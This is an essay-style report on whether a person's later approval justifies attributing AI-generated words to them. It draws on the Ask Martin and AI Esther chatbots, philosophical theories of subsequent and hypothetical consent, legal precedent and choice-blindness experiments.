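# Does later approval justify attributing AI-generated words to a real person?

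## The question, the people affected and the times at which approval can come

Ask Martin is a free chatbot that answers questions in the manner of Martin Seligman, the American psychologist who founded positive psychology, the study of what makes a life go well. One of his former doctoral students and colleagues in China built it from his books and speeches without telling him, and Seligman heard of it only once it worked. He then warmly and publicly approved of it. Language models now write quotations, advice, speeches and whole conversations under the names of real people, often before anyone has asked them. Some of those people later say that they agree with the words or do not mind. Editors, publishers and software companies have to decide whether that approval justifies having used the name.

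### Two people and their chatbots

Seligman told the story in 2023 on the business podcast Positive Leadership, in the episode *Paving the way to positivity (with Dr. Martin Seligman)*. The former student wrote to him that China had a lot of anxiety and depression and too few coaches and psychotherapists, so the team had made "a virtual Seligman". Seligman replied, "What?" The team had also simulated his voice in English and Mandarin, and they invited him to try the system.

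His test was informal. A young stranger had emailed him three questions, asking for advice. He answered two himself. The third was how to stay happy and optimistic in a terrible world, so he put it to Ask Martin, typed out the answer and sent it to her. The next morning she thanked him, above all for the third piece of advice, which she said she would carry with her for the rest of her life. Seligman concluded that the program was a better therapist and coach than he was. One grateful email is weak evidence for that, but it does show that a reader who expected Seligman's own words found nothing in the text to make her doubt they were his. He does not mention telling her that the program wrote the third answer.

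Seligman gave two reasons for welcoming the chatbot. He thought it would help people looking for advice, as well as coaches and therapists. The other reason was a belief about his own role. When the podcast's host asked how policymakers should deal with such systems if they went wrong, he answered that his job had long been to find out what was right, and that he would leave the warnings to people who were better at them. By 2024 he was presenting Ask Martin to a conference of the Institute of Coaching as an example of what coaches could do with AI. But he refused other companies. Ask Martin was free, came from someone he had taught and addressed a shortage of therapists, and his approval of a project on those terms does not extend to other firms that want to use his name.

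Esther Perel, a psychotherapist known for her work on relationships, had a similar surprise but more mixed feelings about it. Women's Agenda's *The perils of the other 'AI'* reports that she told the 2023 SXSW conference she had heard from a friend about a man who trained an "AI Esther" on her podcast to help him through a break-up. She said part of her was flattered, part felt plagiarised and part was deeply concerned about the clinical and ethical implications, but mostly she was fascinated. The answers impressed her, though they were generic, and she doubted that something without a body could offer intimacy.

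Press reports later said that Perel had accepted the chatbot. Her representative denied that she had endorsed it or waived any rights. Her remarks at SXSW are consistent with the denial, because a person can find a copy of herself fascinating, talk about it on stage and take no action against it without giving permission. Anyone judging such a case should look for a statement of approval and be slow to infer approval from good humour or the absence of a lawsuit.

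The two cases also differ in what the recipients knew. The man who built AI Esther made it for himself and knew what he was talking to. Seligman's correspondent thought she was reading Seligman. Seligman's approval was the clearer of the two, but his reader was less informed, which is a first reason to doubt that the named person's approval can settle everything.

### Attribution, and why a convincing voice proves little

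In this report, attribution means presenting words as those of a named real person, whether through quotation marks, a byline, a cloned voice, a face on a screen or a chatbot persona. An essay in someone's style with no name on it doesn't attribute words to anyone. Neither does a likeness alone. For example, a companion robot built in 2016 to look like Scarlett Johansson would attribute words to her only if it spoke as her.

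*Deepfakes and Beyond*, by the philosopher Atay Kozlovski (2025), uses the term "digital duplicates" for AI systems that imitate a specific individual after training on that person's messages, recordings or writings. They are popularly called digital twins or AI clones. Kozlovski sorts them by whether the person is living or dead and whether the person consented. He calls a duplicate of a living person who did not consent an unauthorised deepfake. When the team finished Ask Martin, it therefore belonged in the same category as the cloned voices used in telephone scams, although its builders wanted to relieve a shortage of therapists. The scheme has no category for consent given after the duplicate is made.

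A language model works by predicting which units of text are likely to follow others, as The Yale Review's *My AI Boyfriend* explains. Builders can make it sound like a particular person, such as Seligman, by training it on that person's books and talks or by supplying passages from them with each question. The likeliest next words then shift towards that person's vocabulary, examples and habits of argument. No step in this process involves asking the person or checking what they believe, so a fluent sentence in their manner is good evidence of how they write but weak evidence of what they think.

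Kozlovski tested a chatbot of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, by asking it what the Holocaust was. It described "a tragic and devastating event in our history", which the real Himmler would hardly have said. Anyone can catch that error because Himmler's views are notorious. A chatbot of a living psychologist or doctor will make smaller errors, and sometimes only that person will be able to see them.

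Seligman has since come close to the same point. FlexOS, a commercial site about AI at work, reports that in a March 2026 keynote he recounted asking the chatbot Claude whether it looked for internal consistency or for truth that matches reality. Claude replied that it was "strictly a coherence machine", and Seligman built part of his talk on that answer. The distinction matters for a digital duplicate because an answer can be consistent with everything Seligman published up to 2023 and still be something he would reject today or has never considered.

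### When the yes arrives

An invented case helps to separate the times at which approval can come. The editor of a hospital newsletter is writing about a change to the night shifts and wants a quotation from Dr Ines Varga, a sleep researcher. He has a language model write one: "The new night rota will put patients at risk." On Wednesday he prints it in quotation marks under her name. Suppose Varga approves the quotation at some point that week.

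If she says it on Monday, before the model has written anything, she gives advance consent. She agrees to let the editor attribute AI-generated words to her, and she can set limits, such as that the words must only discuss sleep and must not accuse any colleague by name. She cannot vouch for the sentence because it has not been written yet.

If she reads and approves the sentence on Tuesday, before the newsletter is printed, she gives pre-publication approval. Before approving it, she can change "will" to "may", or refuse. If she lets the sentence through, Wednesday's readers get words she already stands behind, much as they would if a press officer had drafted them for her.

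If she says yes on Friday, that is later approval. By then readers have had the quotation for two days, and some may have acted on it. She could still refuse and get a correction, but it would come too late for anyone who had read the line and moved on. Her approval would tell people where she stands from Friday, but the newsletter would still have credited her on Wednesday with a remark she had neither made nor seen.

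On Wednesday the editor relied on predicted approval, meaning that he forecast her answer instead of asking for it. He was sure she would agree, so he may feel that he always had her approval. If she agrees on Friday, his forecast was correct. Theories of subsequent consent differ on whether a correct forecast followed by actual approval amounts to consent.

People tend to say simply that someone "approved", without saying when. Seligman gave more than one kind of approval. He read the advice to the young woman before sending it under his own name, which was pre-publication approval. His welcome to Ask Martin was later approval of any answers the chatbot had already given to other people, and it worked as advance consent to the answers that came after. A critic who objects that he was never asked and a defender who replies that he said yes may both be right, because they may be talking about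 different answers from the same program.

### One text, or everything the system will say

Approval also varies in how much it covers. Item approval covers one particular text. Varga's yes on Tuesday or Friday covers nine words, all of which she has read. Blanket approval covers everything a system will say in someone's name. If the editor builds a "Dr Varga" chatbot for the hospital's staff and Varga tells him to go ahead, she is approving sentences that do not exist yet, for people she will not meet, perhaps on subjects unrelated to sleep.

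Item approval rests on reading the words, while blanket approval usually rests on a small sample and trust in the producer. Seligman knew what he was endorsing when he sent one answer about optimism. When he recommends Ask Martin to people in general, he relies on that answer, any others he tried and his former student's good faith. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), a paper on AI duplicates of Holocaust witnesses, raises questions about the conditions for making a duplicate at all, including how much a person must know for blanket approval to count and whether she can withdraw it.

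Blanket approval can come before or after the texts go out. Someone might naturally say afterwards, "Whatever it has told people so far is fine by me." This is the weakest combination of scope and timing, because the speaker has not read the texts and can no longer stop them from reaching people.

### Who has something at stake

Varga, as the person named, has the most obvious stake. Her reputation and her control over what others take her to believe are at risk, and the hospital's managers will ring her if they are angry. She has a claim even if nobody is fooled. Kozlovski describes a hypothetical case from the philosopher Paula Sweeney in which John makes a chatbot of his former partner, Abigail, for his own use. John knows it is a chatbot, but Sweeney argues that Abigail still has a grievance, close to harassment, because he is carrying on a relationship with her that she wanted to end.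 Other people's approval also cannot simply replace the named person's own. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* raises the problem of relatives who license a duplicate of a dead person and then use it to promote a political cause that the person was known to oppose.

The audience may still be harmed even if the person imitated later approves. In a case that Kozlovski retells from *The New Yorker*, callers used cloned voices one night to convince a couple, Robin and Steve, that a gunman was holding Steve's elderly parents. The couple sent $750. If the parents had said the next day that they did not mind the use of their voices, Robin and Steve would still have lost the money and spent part of a night in terror. A fabricated quotation in a hospital newsletter is far less serious than robbery by telephone, but a nurse who turns down a shift because a sleep researcher seems to have warned against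 it has also acted on words that nobody said. For the same reason, a fabricated quotation in journalism wrongs readers as well as the person quoted.

The producer is whoever makes or publishes the words. Here that is the editor, and in Seligman's case it is the team in China. Producers gain from using the person's name, and they are usually the ones who ask for approval and report having received it. Perel's experience is a good reason to want the person's own statement. The person named can also be the producer. When Seligman typed out the chatbot's answer and sent it, he passed off its words as his own, and only the woman who received them was left to object.

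The words may also mention or affect third parties, whom nobody asks. Varga's sentence accuses whoever drew up the rota of endangering patients. If the rota is safe, her approval on Friday doesn't help the people accused, and it probably makes matters worse for them because a real expert now stands behind the accusation.

### Enough for what?

Arguments about whether later approval is "enough" often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. One is whether publishing was permissible at the time, which depends on what the editor knew and had done by Wednesday. Another is whether Varga, the person named, still has a complaint against the editor. A third is whether the attribution may stand from now on, which affects everyone who will read the page next week.

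Most combinations of answers are possible. Varga might write back, "I agree with it, leave it up, and never do that to me again." The quotation may then stay, perhaps with a note on how it came about, but she still has a complaint and plainly thinks the editor should not have printed it. Or suppose she gave advance consent on Monday within clear limits and the editor kept to them, but by Friday new data have changed her mind. The editor did nothing wrong and she has no complaint, but the line should not stay up as her present view. She might also not mind the quotation, which would settle her complaint but leave readers believing that she spoke to the newsletter.

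Seligman tells the story with delight and has no remaining complaint. That doesn't show that his former student was entitled to build the chatbot without asking, because a person can be glad of what someone did and still think they should have asked first. Perel may still have a complaint, and her representative's denial that she had waived her rights was meant to keep that possibility open. Permissibility at the time is the hardest of the three to establish by later approval. For a yes on Friday to make Wednesday's publication permissible, it would have to change the moral status of something the editor had already done before he had any answer.

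## Whether later approval counts as consent

If Dr Varga had told the hospital editor on Tuesday that he could print the sentence, he would not have wronged her by printing it. Likewise, a hairdresser who cuts your hair wrongs you only if you haven't given permission. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd called this the moral magic of consent, because a few words of permission can make someone a dinner guest who would otherwise be a trespasser.

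The law professor Jonathan Witmer-Rich (2011), in *It's Good to be Autonomous*, defines consent as a communicative act that changes the rights and duties of two people towards each other. Varga has a claim over which words go out under her name, and by saying yes she waives it for one editor and one sentence. She waives only her own claim, so her consent doesn't change what the editor owes his readers or the managers whom the sentence accuses.

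People act on permissions, so it seems that a permission must exist before they act. In *Fickle Consent*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty imagines Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear. On the morning of the appointment, Alfred loses his nerve and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always does this and will later say it would have been fine to go ahead. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear that day. Dougherty leaves open whether consent can come from the future. If it can, his example suggests that even a confident forecast of it does not outweigh a refusal today.

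Varga's case is less clear because nobody had asked her and she had not refused. If she had told the editor never to make up quotations for her, her approval on Friday would contradict that refusal, and Alfred's case would be a close match. Later approval has its best chance of counting as consent when the person had said nothing beforehand.

### From a parent's wager to "not minding"

The idea came out of arguments about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will come to see the restrictions as wise. He called what they hope for "future-oriented consent". Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed the idea in more detail. She based her account of when coercing someone for their own welfare is justified on that person's actual consent,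 which could come afterwards. Many critics objected, and most of them were persuasive. When the philosopher Eric Chwang (2009) took the idea up again in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, he reported that his colleagues considered it "dead in the water".

Dworkin and Carter were writing about interference meant to benefit the person interfered with. The editor wanted a quotation for his story, so he can't claim whatever credit a parent gets for good motives. The builders of Ask Martin had a good motive, but they were trying to help anxious people in China, not Seligman. Chwang's version fits these cases better because it doesn't depend on the motive or on whether the person benefits.

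Chwang argues that when people consent beforehand, as they ordinarily do, they have an attitude of not minding, which need not involve desire. You can consent to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing you were going to your own. You may even prefer that the other person had not acted, but you give up the right to press charges or demand compensation. People can have this attitude towards last week's dinner as easily as next week's. Chwang concludes that if it gives advance consent its moral force, it should have the same force when it comes afterwards.

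Chwang gives a minor, recent example from his own experience. A graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and then asked permission. Chwang had no wish for the student to cite it, but he did not mind and said so. He likes the case because gratitude doesn't complicate it.

The example is quite different from an invented quotation, though, because the student was citing something Chwang had actually written. If the student had instead made up a sentence, put it in quotation marks and credited it to Chwang, he might still not mind, but the dissertation would mislead its examiners regardless.

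### Agreement, gratitude and forgiveness

When a producer reports that someone "approved" of words published in her name, "approved" could refer to any of several attitudes. On Chwang's account, only one of them is consent.

Varga might write on Friday, "That is exactly what I think." She would be agreeing with the sentence, but she may still mind a great deal that the editor attributed it to her.

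She might also be glad, perhaps because the managers read the newsletter and changed the rota. The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer described a man whom a gang of hoodlums knocks out, so that he misses a plane that later explodes. VanDeVeer meant the case as an objection to subsequent consent, since the gang wronged the man even though he is grateful. Chwang agrees that the gang wronged him but denies that this counts against his own view, because the man can be grateful and still demand compensation. In Chwang's own example, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be pleased with the outcome and still ask the prankster to pay for the soaked belongings. By this standard, Seligman's readiness to recommend Ask Martin, with no sign of a complaint, is better evidence of consent than his delight in it.

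Forgiveness is harder to classify. Varga might forgive the editor by writing, "You shouldn't have done it, but I won't make a fuss." Chwang tentatively suggests that subsequent consent may simply be forgiveness, though he is unsure whether someone can forgive a brother for a betrayal and still take him to court. He would do better to drop the suggestion, because people forgive what they regard as wrongs. If Varga forgives the editor, she confirms that he wronged her on Wednesday.

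The remaining possibility is "I don't mind," but even this has to be an attitude she actually holds. Chwang notes that having no attitude is different from not minding. A researcher who has never seen the newsletter has not consented by failing to complain, so the producer cannot count a lack of complaints as approval.

### Whether a yes can reach backwards

Many philosophers think the phrase "subsequent consent" is a mistake. Peter Gardner, writing about paternalism in education, observed that consenting, like giving permission, concerns the present or the future. VanDeVeer argued that people who are able to give up a right have it until they give it up, and he found it "surpassingly mysterious" how something they did later could remove the right they had at the time. By that argument, Varga still had her right on Wednesday. Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher, doubted that anyone could make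 the notion coherent. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) takes up Tziporah Kasachkoff's example of theft. If you steal my property and I come to approve of it, you still stole it, and my approval can't turn the theft into a loan. On this view, later approval is more like forgiveness, or approval of an act that was wrong when it happened, than consent.

Chwang replies that nothing has to travel back in time. He compares the editor to someone who can get a bank loan today because they will repay it later. But the bank lends because it expects repayment, and if the borrower defaults, the bank still had reason to lend. So the example shows how an expectation can justify an act, but not how a later event could change the standing of an act already done.

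The argument from "not minding" also has a gap. Varga can stop wanting an apology from Friday onwards, but that doesn't show that Varga was never wronged, just as writing off a debt doesn't show that the borrower never owed anything. Chwang describes the attitude as a decision not to seek compensation "for an infringement on my liberty", which seems to concede that there was an infringement. He may be right that the attitude is the same before and after the act, but an attitude that prevents a wrong beforehand seems only to settle it afterwards.

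In a reply titled *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, the philosopher Angela Sun (2025) raises the same worry with a medical case. A patient with a broken nose agrees to an operation to restore its function but clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting which patients will be happy with their results, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient wakes up and loves his new nose. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him. She then changes the story so that the patient is upset at first but no longer minds after a few years. On Chwang's view, the surgeon turns out not to have acted wrongly, and Sun finds that implausible.

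Sun's patient refused and Varga did not, so the case for treating later approval as consent is stronger for him. Sun also limits her argument to serious bodily interventions and thinks that consent over property may follow other norms. Using someone's name in a newsletter is not a bodily intervention, and a name is not quite property either. But the second version of the story applies well to Varga. If he is furious on Friday and no longer cares five years later, it would be odd to conclude that the editor did nothing wrong after all.

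Gunderson also argues that such rights protect people from incursions, and that people control when to lift this protection by giving or withholding consent. A right would offer little protection, he says, if everyone had to wait and see whether its holder would waive it. If Friday's answer settled whether the editor violated Varga's claim, then on Wednesday neither of them could have known whether he was violating it, and he could not have used the claim to decide what to do.

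### Chance, second thoughts, mind control and sex

Chwang answers most of the remaining objections in the same way, by arguing that each is as much of a problem for prior consent.

One objection, raised by VanDeVeer, is that the person might die before she has the chance to consent, so the morality of the act would depend on luck. Chwang replies that an act can be judged either by how things actually turn out or by what the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed to an operation. Judged by the facts, the surgeon operated without consent, so prior consent is subject to luck too. Judged by her reasonable expectations, she did nothing wrong, and neither did an editor who had excellent reason to expect approval from someone who died before giving it. The objection works only if the critic applies one standard to prior consent and the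 other to later consent.

This seems right in principle, but the surgeon did not know there was anything to check. The editor knew he had no answer from Varga and could have got one by telephone. Chwang concedes that in practice later consent may be much less certain than prior consent, so that people will often not be confident enough of getting it to act. His best example comes from John Stuart Mill, who imagined an official seizing a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Newsletters have deadlines too, but running a story without a quotation puts nobody in danger.

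The reply also has an important drawback here. Chwang accepts that if reasonable expectation is the standard, then strictly speaking consent "conveys no power at all", because the expectation provides the justification. Varga's yes on Friday would then show that the editor had predicted it correctly, but it would not help justify publishing the words. Anyone who wants the approval itself to justify the publication has to judge the editor's decision by what happened afterwards.

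Kasachkoff worried that someone might be grateful for an intervention, later regret it, and later still be grateful again, and it isn't obvious which attitude should decide the matter. Chwang answers that people also waver before an act. Feinberg gave most weight to a person's most fully voluntary decision, and Dworkin allowed earlier consent to prevail if it expressly ruled out a later change of heart.

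Any wavering before publication ends when the words are published. The editor can check with Varga on Tuesday night and print on Wednesday. After publication there is no such deadline, and Varga can approve a quotation in March and withdraw her approval in June while it is still online. If she does so only because new data have changed her mind about the rota, she has no grievance against the editor. The case is different if she learns in June that he also invented quotations from six of her colleagues, and now minds what he did to her. Chwang's account leaves open whether her attitude in March or in June counts.

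The mind control objection is that a mad scientist could brainwash people into approving of whatever he had done to them. Chwang answers that brainwashing also invalidates consent given beforehand, because in both cases it bypasses the person's rational faculties. He admits that he leaves the line between proper and improper causes of consent "nebulous".

Publication is one of the causes of the approval that follows it. On Tuesday Varga could have refused with one short email. By Friday the sentence is in print, colleagues may have congratulated her on it, and a denial would embarrass the hospital and draw attention to her. Her reasoning works normally throughout, so this is not brainwashing, but the editor has made it easier for her to say yes than no. People can also come to adopt and defend words they did not choose, which affects how far anyone should trust such approval.

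The last objection concerns sexual consent. Don Juan has sex with women who refuse him, confident that they will always approve later. This is rape, whatever they say later. Chwang first suggests that Don Juan was arguably permitted to have sex with a woman who did not welcome it but afterwards did not mind it. This result is hard to accept and counts against his theory. He then grants that Don Juan acts wrongly, because in sexual matters refusal usually outweighs consent given at other times. This also explains why consenting yesterday does not permit anyone to ignore a refusal today. He contrasts this with an agreement to sell some Beatles albums, where a change of mind deserves less protection.

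The priority of refusal applies well to attributed speech. If someone has told a publisher not to use her name, the publisher may not go ahead in the hope that she will later approve. If she has said nothing, how strict to be presumably depends on the subject. A remark about shift patterns is closer to the records, whereas an invented account of someone's marriage or loss of faith is much more intimate.

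### What courts do with later consent

Criminal courts in Britain and the United States give later consent no weight. Witmer-Rich finds that they do not even use it to reduce a completed offence to an attempted one. The opposite view appears in the Statute of Westminster of 1285, which made it a crime to ravish a woman who "neither assented before nor after", but no modern court follows it.

Witmer-Rich asks which theory of consent would explain why courts refuse to accept consent given after the event. Mill held that individuals are the best judges of their own interests. If courts valued consent for that reason, they should accept it afterwards, because people usually judge an event best once it is over, just as, in Witmer-Rich's comparison, your opinion of a film is worth more after you have seen it. Feinberg held that people are sovereign over their own lives, and the legal philosopher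 Joseph Raz held that making one's own choices is part of living well. Both theories explain the courts' refusal, because someone who consents to a past event can no longer influence whether it happens. Witmer-Rich prefers Raz's theory because Feinberg's would also let people bind themselves irrevocably in advance, which courts rarely allow.

The same division applies to attributed speech. Varga's claim plausibly protects her reputation and interests, and also lets her decide what people hear from her. Her approval on Friday can be good evidence that the editor did her no harm, because by then she has read the sentence and seen how people reacted. But it comes too late to restore the choice he took from her on Wednesday.

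Witmer-Rich finds an exception in property crime. In *Holsey v. State* (Georgia, 1908), a man rode someone else's mule without permission. The owner offered him a choice between a whipping and paying for the animal, and he paid. The state prosecuted him anyway. The appeal court reversed the conviction, holding that the owner had given a kind of "ex post facto consent", but it limited the ruling to offences that involve only private property wrongs and no crime against society. Witmer-Rich regards the case as a civil dispute that was prosecuted as a crime.

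Varga's own complaint, like the mule owner's, is private, and she may drop it for money, out of kindness or because she is busy. But she can't drop the complaint of the nurse who turned down a shift because of the quotation. Civil law has a fuller doctrine of after-the-fact endorsement, called ratification, which has its own conditions.

### Predicted approval

On Wednesday the editor had only a prediction that approval would come. Philosophers call something close to this hypothetical consent, meaning what a person would agree to under certain conditions. In the standard case, an unconscious patient in an emergency room needs a blood transfusion, and doctors feel entitled to give it because she would have agreed if she had been awake.

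David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) sets out two reasons to doubt that hypothetical consent can matter. First, consent is a power, and powers have effects only when people use them, just as water you would have had in other circumstances does nothing for your thirst. Second, hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the explanation of why treating a patient is justified. She would have agreed because she wants to live, and her wanting to live is already a reason to treat her.

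That second argument is especially awkward for the editor. Varga would have agreed with the sentence because she thinks the rota is dangerous. If she is right, the editor has a reason to print that the rota is dangerous, under his own name or with a reference to her research. Her reasons for believing the sentence don't give him a reason to tell readers that she said it.

Enoch still thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He compares the first patient with an unconscious Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions. Neither has consented and both would benefit, yet there is some moral difference between treating one and treating the other. To explain it, he separates two concerns that are usually both called autonomy. Nonalienation means living in line with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the last say. He illustrates sovereignty with his daughter,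 who sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but it is his dinner, so if he insists, the decision is his. Hypothetical consent can sometimes address the concern about nonalienation but never the one about sovereignty, because even if someone would have decided a certain way, she has not been allowed to decide.

Predicted approval therefore makes a limited difference. Crediting Varga with praise for 24-hour shifts, which goes against everything she has worked for, is worse than crediting her with a warning she would endorse. But predicting her approval does not address her complaint that the editor never let her decide. Sovereignty matters less for the unconscious patient, who cannot decide anything, whereas Varga was at work with her telephone on and the editor could have asked her.

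Enoch also discusses a composer who seems to have made a slip in a score. Correcting it might respect even her sovereignty, unless she insists that it is no mistake. Similarly, an editor who fixes the grammar of something Varga did say can claim to be carrying out her decision, but if he invents the whole sentence, she has made no decision for him to carry out.

In a footnote, Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil that should worry anyone who relies on predictions of consent. An absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Similarly, a producer who correctly predicts that an expert would have said yes may still anger her by not asking.

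### Fifty invented quotations

Suppose a producer has a language model write fifty quotations, credits each to a different living expert and publishes them without asking the experts. He expects 90% of them to approve. When he later writes to all fifty, forty-five reply that they do not mind, as he predicted, and five disown the words.

Whether he acted permissibly towards them depends on which of the theories is correct.

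| What decides permissibility | The 45 who do not mind | The 5 who disown the words |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable expectation, if 90% is high enough | Not wronged | Not wronged |
| Reasonable expectation, if 90% is too low | Wronged | Wronged |
| The actual outcome | Not wronged | Wronged |
| Consent given beforehand | Wronged, but have dropped the complaint | Wronged, and the complaint stands |

The producer had the same evidence about all fifty experts, so if his expectation of approval decides the matter, publishing the quotations wronged either all of them or none, even if five are outraged and forty-five are content. There is a precedent for the lenient version, in which none were wronged, in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter on rescuing people from their own impaired decisions. If a man condemns you for pulling him back from an unsafe bridge, you were still justified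 as long as you did not know that he would refuse, but any further interference would be wrong. By the same reasoning, the producer would have to take down the five quotations as soon as he heard the objections, but the original publication would not have been wrong. However, the argument concerns people whose judgment is substantially impaired, and all fifty experts could have answered an email.

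A 90% chance of approval is also probably not high enough. Chwang names no threshold, but a sensible one would surely be higher when asking is easy. The producer was also relying on fifty experts to approve. If each independently has a 90% chance of approving, the chance that all fifty approve is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. He could therefore be almost certain at the time that he was crediting someone with words they would disown, although he did not know whom. Even with a 99% chance for each expert, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one objection. To have an even chance of no objections, he would need to be about 98.6% sure of each expert.

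An average can also leave out what he knew about particular people. If all five had said publicly that nobody should put AI-written words in their mouths, he could not reasonably have applied the 90% figure to them.

If whether an act was permissible depends on whether the person later approves, then later approval does make a difference, and the five who did not approve have a legitimate complaint. But the producer did the same thing to all fifty people with the same knowledge, and on this view he acted permissibly forty-five times and wrongly five times. Chwang can make this less troubling, because he allows that praise and blame might depend on expectations even where right and wrong depend on the facts. The producer would then be equally to blame, or equally blameless, for all fifty. He still could not have known on the day which ones he was permitted to publish.

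Real replies would also be messier. Suppose that only thirty experts say they do not mind and fifteen never answer. Not minding is an attitude, and the producer has no evidence that the fifteen have it. On the outcome standard, he does not know whether he wronged them. If one of them dies without seeing the quotation, she will never have approved it.

The verdict in the last row is the most believable. The producer could have asked all fifty people and did not, so his single act that day had the same moral standing towards each of them. Their replies still matter, because forty-five of them have released him from any apology and he must now put things right with the other five. Accepting this verdict means giving up the claim that approval made the forty-five publications permissible when he made them. That may seem too stern for low-stakes cases like the student's citation, but there it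 only implies that the student should have asked first, which is presumably why he wrote to Chwang.

### Excusing one act and licensing a practice

Varga may excuse the editor for any reason she likes, and once she has, other people should not revive the complaint on her behalf. But a policy of publishing first and asking later applies to people who have not excused anything, and a producer who adopts it knows that some of them never will.

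Dougherty argues that the rules of consent get their authority from how well they serve people and how easily people can follow them, and such a policy can be assessed the same way. A rule that looks to present consent does well on both counts, because you can usually ask. A rule that gave force to future consent would often be hard to follow, because people are poor at predicting one another. He also worries that a wider gap between what someone did and the evidence of consent makes it easier for a wrongdoer to plead an honest mistake. He makes that point about past consent, but it applies at least as strongly to consent that does not exist yet. A producer accused of fabricating quotations would only have to make it plausible that he had expected approval.

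The policy also shifts work to the people named, since anyone with a public reputation would have to watch for sentences they never said and object to each one in time. People who are busy or don't read the publication would miss theirs, and others would be tempted to take their silence for approval.

Chwang's theory does not support the policy either. He argues that later consent can have moral force in principle, but he thinks a conscientious person who accepts this must consider whether the other person will mind later as well as whether they mind now. A producer who ignores whether the person minds now because he is confident they won't mind later is applying only the part of the theory that suits him.

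Varga's reply on Friday could also give permission for next time. If she writes, "Fine, and you can do it again as long as it's about sleep," the editor has advance consent within that limit. If she writes only that she does not mind, he still has to ring her before the next quotation, and he still does not know whether the cardiologist he plans to quote the week after would agree.

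## Whether the approval is reliable

When Dr Varga writes on Friday that the newsletter's sentence is exactly what she thinks, she could be mistaken about her own view. She has already read the sentence by then, so she has to compare it with her memory of what she thought before. People seem to be worse at this comparison than they think, although psychologists disagree about how much worse. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers secretly swapped a person's answer for a different one and checked whether the person objected.

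### Defending an answer you did not give

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known of these experiments, in which people picked the more attractive face from each of several pairs. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, there were 120 participants and 15 pairs of photographs of women. For six of the pairs, the experimenter handed back a photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. For three of those six, he used a card trick to hand back the face they had rejected.

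Participants caught 13% of the swaps as they happened. After the experiment, 70% of the swaps were still undetected, according to a summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some participants justified their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Few people care which of two strangers is prettier, so this is weak evidence about an expert's opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested moral opinions, which are closer to an expert's, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. Half rated general principles, and the other half rated issues then in the news, such as government surveillance of email. Some statements on the first page were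 printed on a lightly glued slip that came off when the participant turned the page, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to read people's email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked participants to read out three of their answers, two of them reversed, and explain them.

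Participants corrected 47.2% of the reversed answers, including those they mentioned only in the debriefing, when they said something had felt wrong. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Three raters who did not know the original answers then read transcripts of the explanations. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. People were more likely to catch a reversal when they had answered strongly, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Participants who described themselves as having strong moral opinions were no more likely to catch reversals.

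Varga has an advantage over these participants because she works on sleep. Politically active people caught more of the reversals on current issues than on abstract principles, which suggests that familiarity with a subject helps. Varga may be less reliable on parts of an attributed text that are just outside her field, such as hospital staffing budgets.

Some of the later results have not been replicated. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered participants' answers on campaign issues during a Swedish general election, so that the participants appeared to belong to the opposing political camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and the researchers reported that some then shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried a similar procedure in Argentina, described in *A massive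 experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so they seem to have registered it at some level.

Detection also depends heavily on the method. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers in an experiment that used a paper survey and a magic trick, and 41% in another whose procedure looked less magical. One explanation the paper offers is that people don't expect ink to change, so they take a paper form as proof of what they answered, whereas they have seen software go wrong. If so, a named person may more readily accept that she said something when she reads it in print than when she reads it in a chat window.

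### Hearing yourself say another word

A cloned voice is harder to disown than print, which is visibly separate from the person. One experiment came close to testing this. *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) used the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Participants heard their own voices through headphones as they spoke. On four of 250 words, the researchers blocked the live sound and played a recording of the same person saying another colour. For example, a participant who said *grå* (grey) heard herself say *grön* (green). The screen then showed the question "What did you say?"

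Lind and colleagues analysed 155 word substitutions among 78 people. When the recording started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the real word, participants detected 32% of the substitutions, and most of those who detected one had only a vague suspicion. Across all timings, 91 substitutions went undetected, and in 85% of these the speaker believed she had said the inserted word.

In 35 of the 91 cases, people reported the word they had heard. In another 42, they took it for their own mistake and gave the right colour, either correcting themselves aloud or admitting afterwards that they had corrected it. So a speaker may accept that she said something and still reject it. Someone who hears a convincing clone of her voice might conclude, "I must have said that, but I was wrong." She would then have a false memory of saying the words without approving of them.

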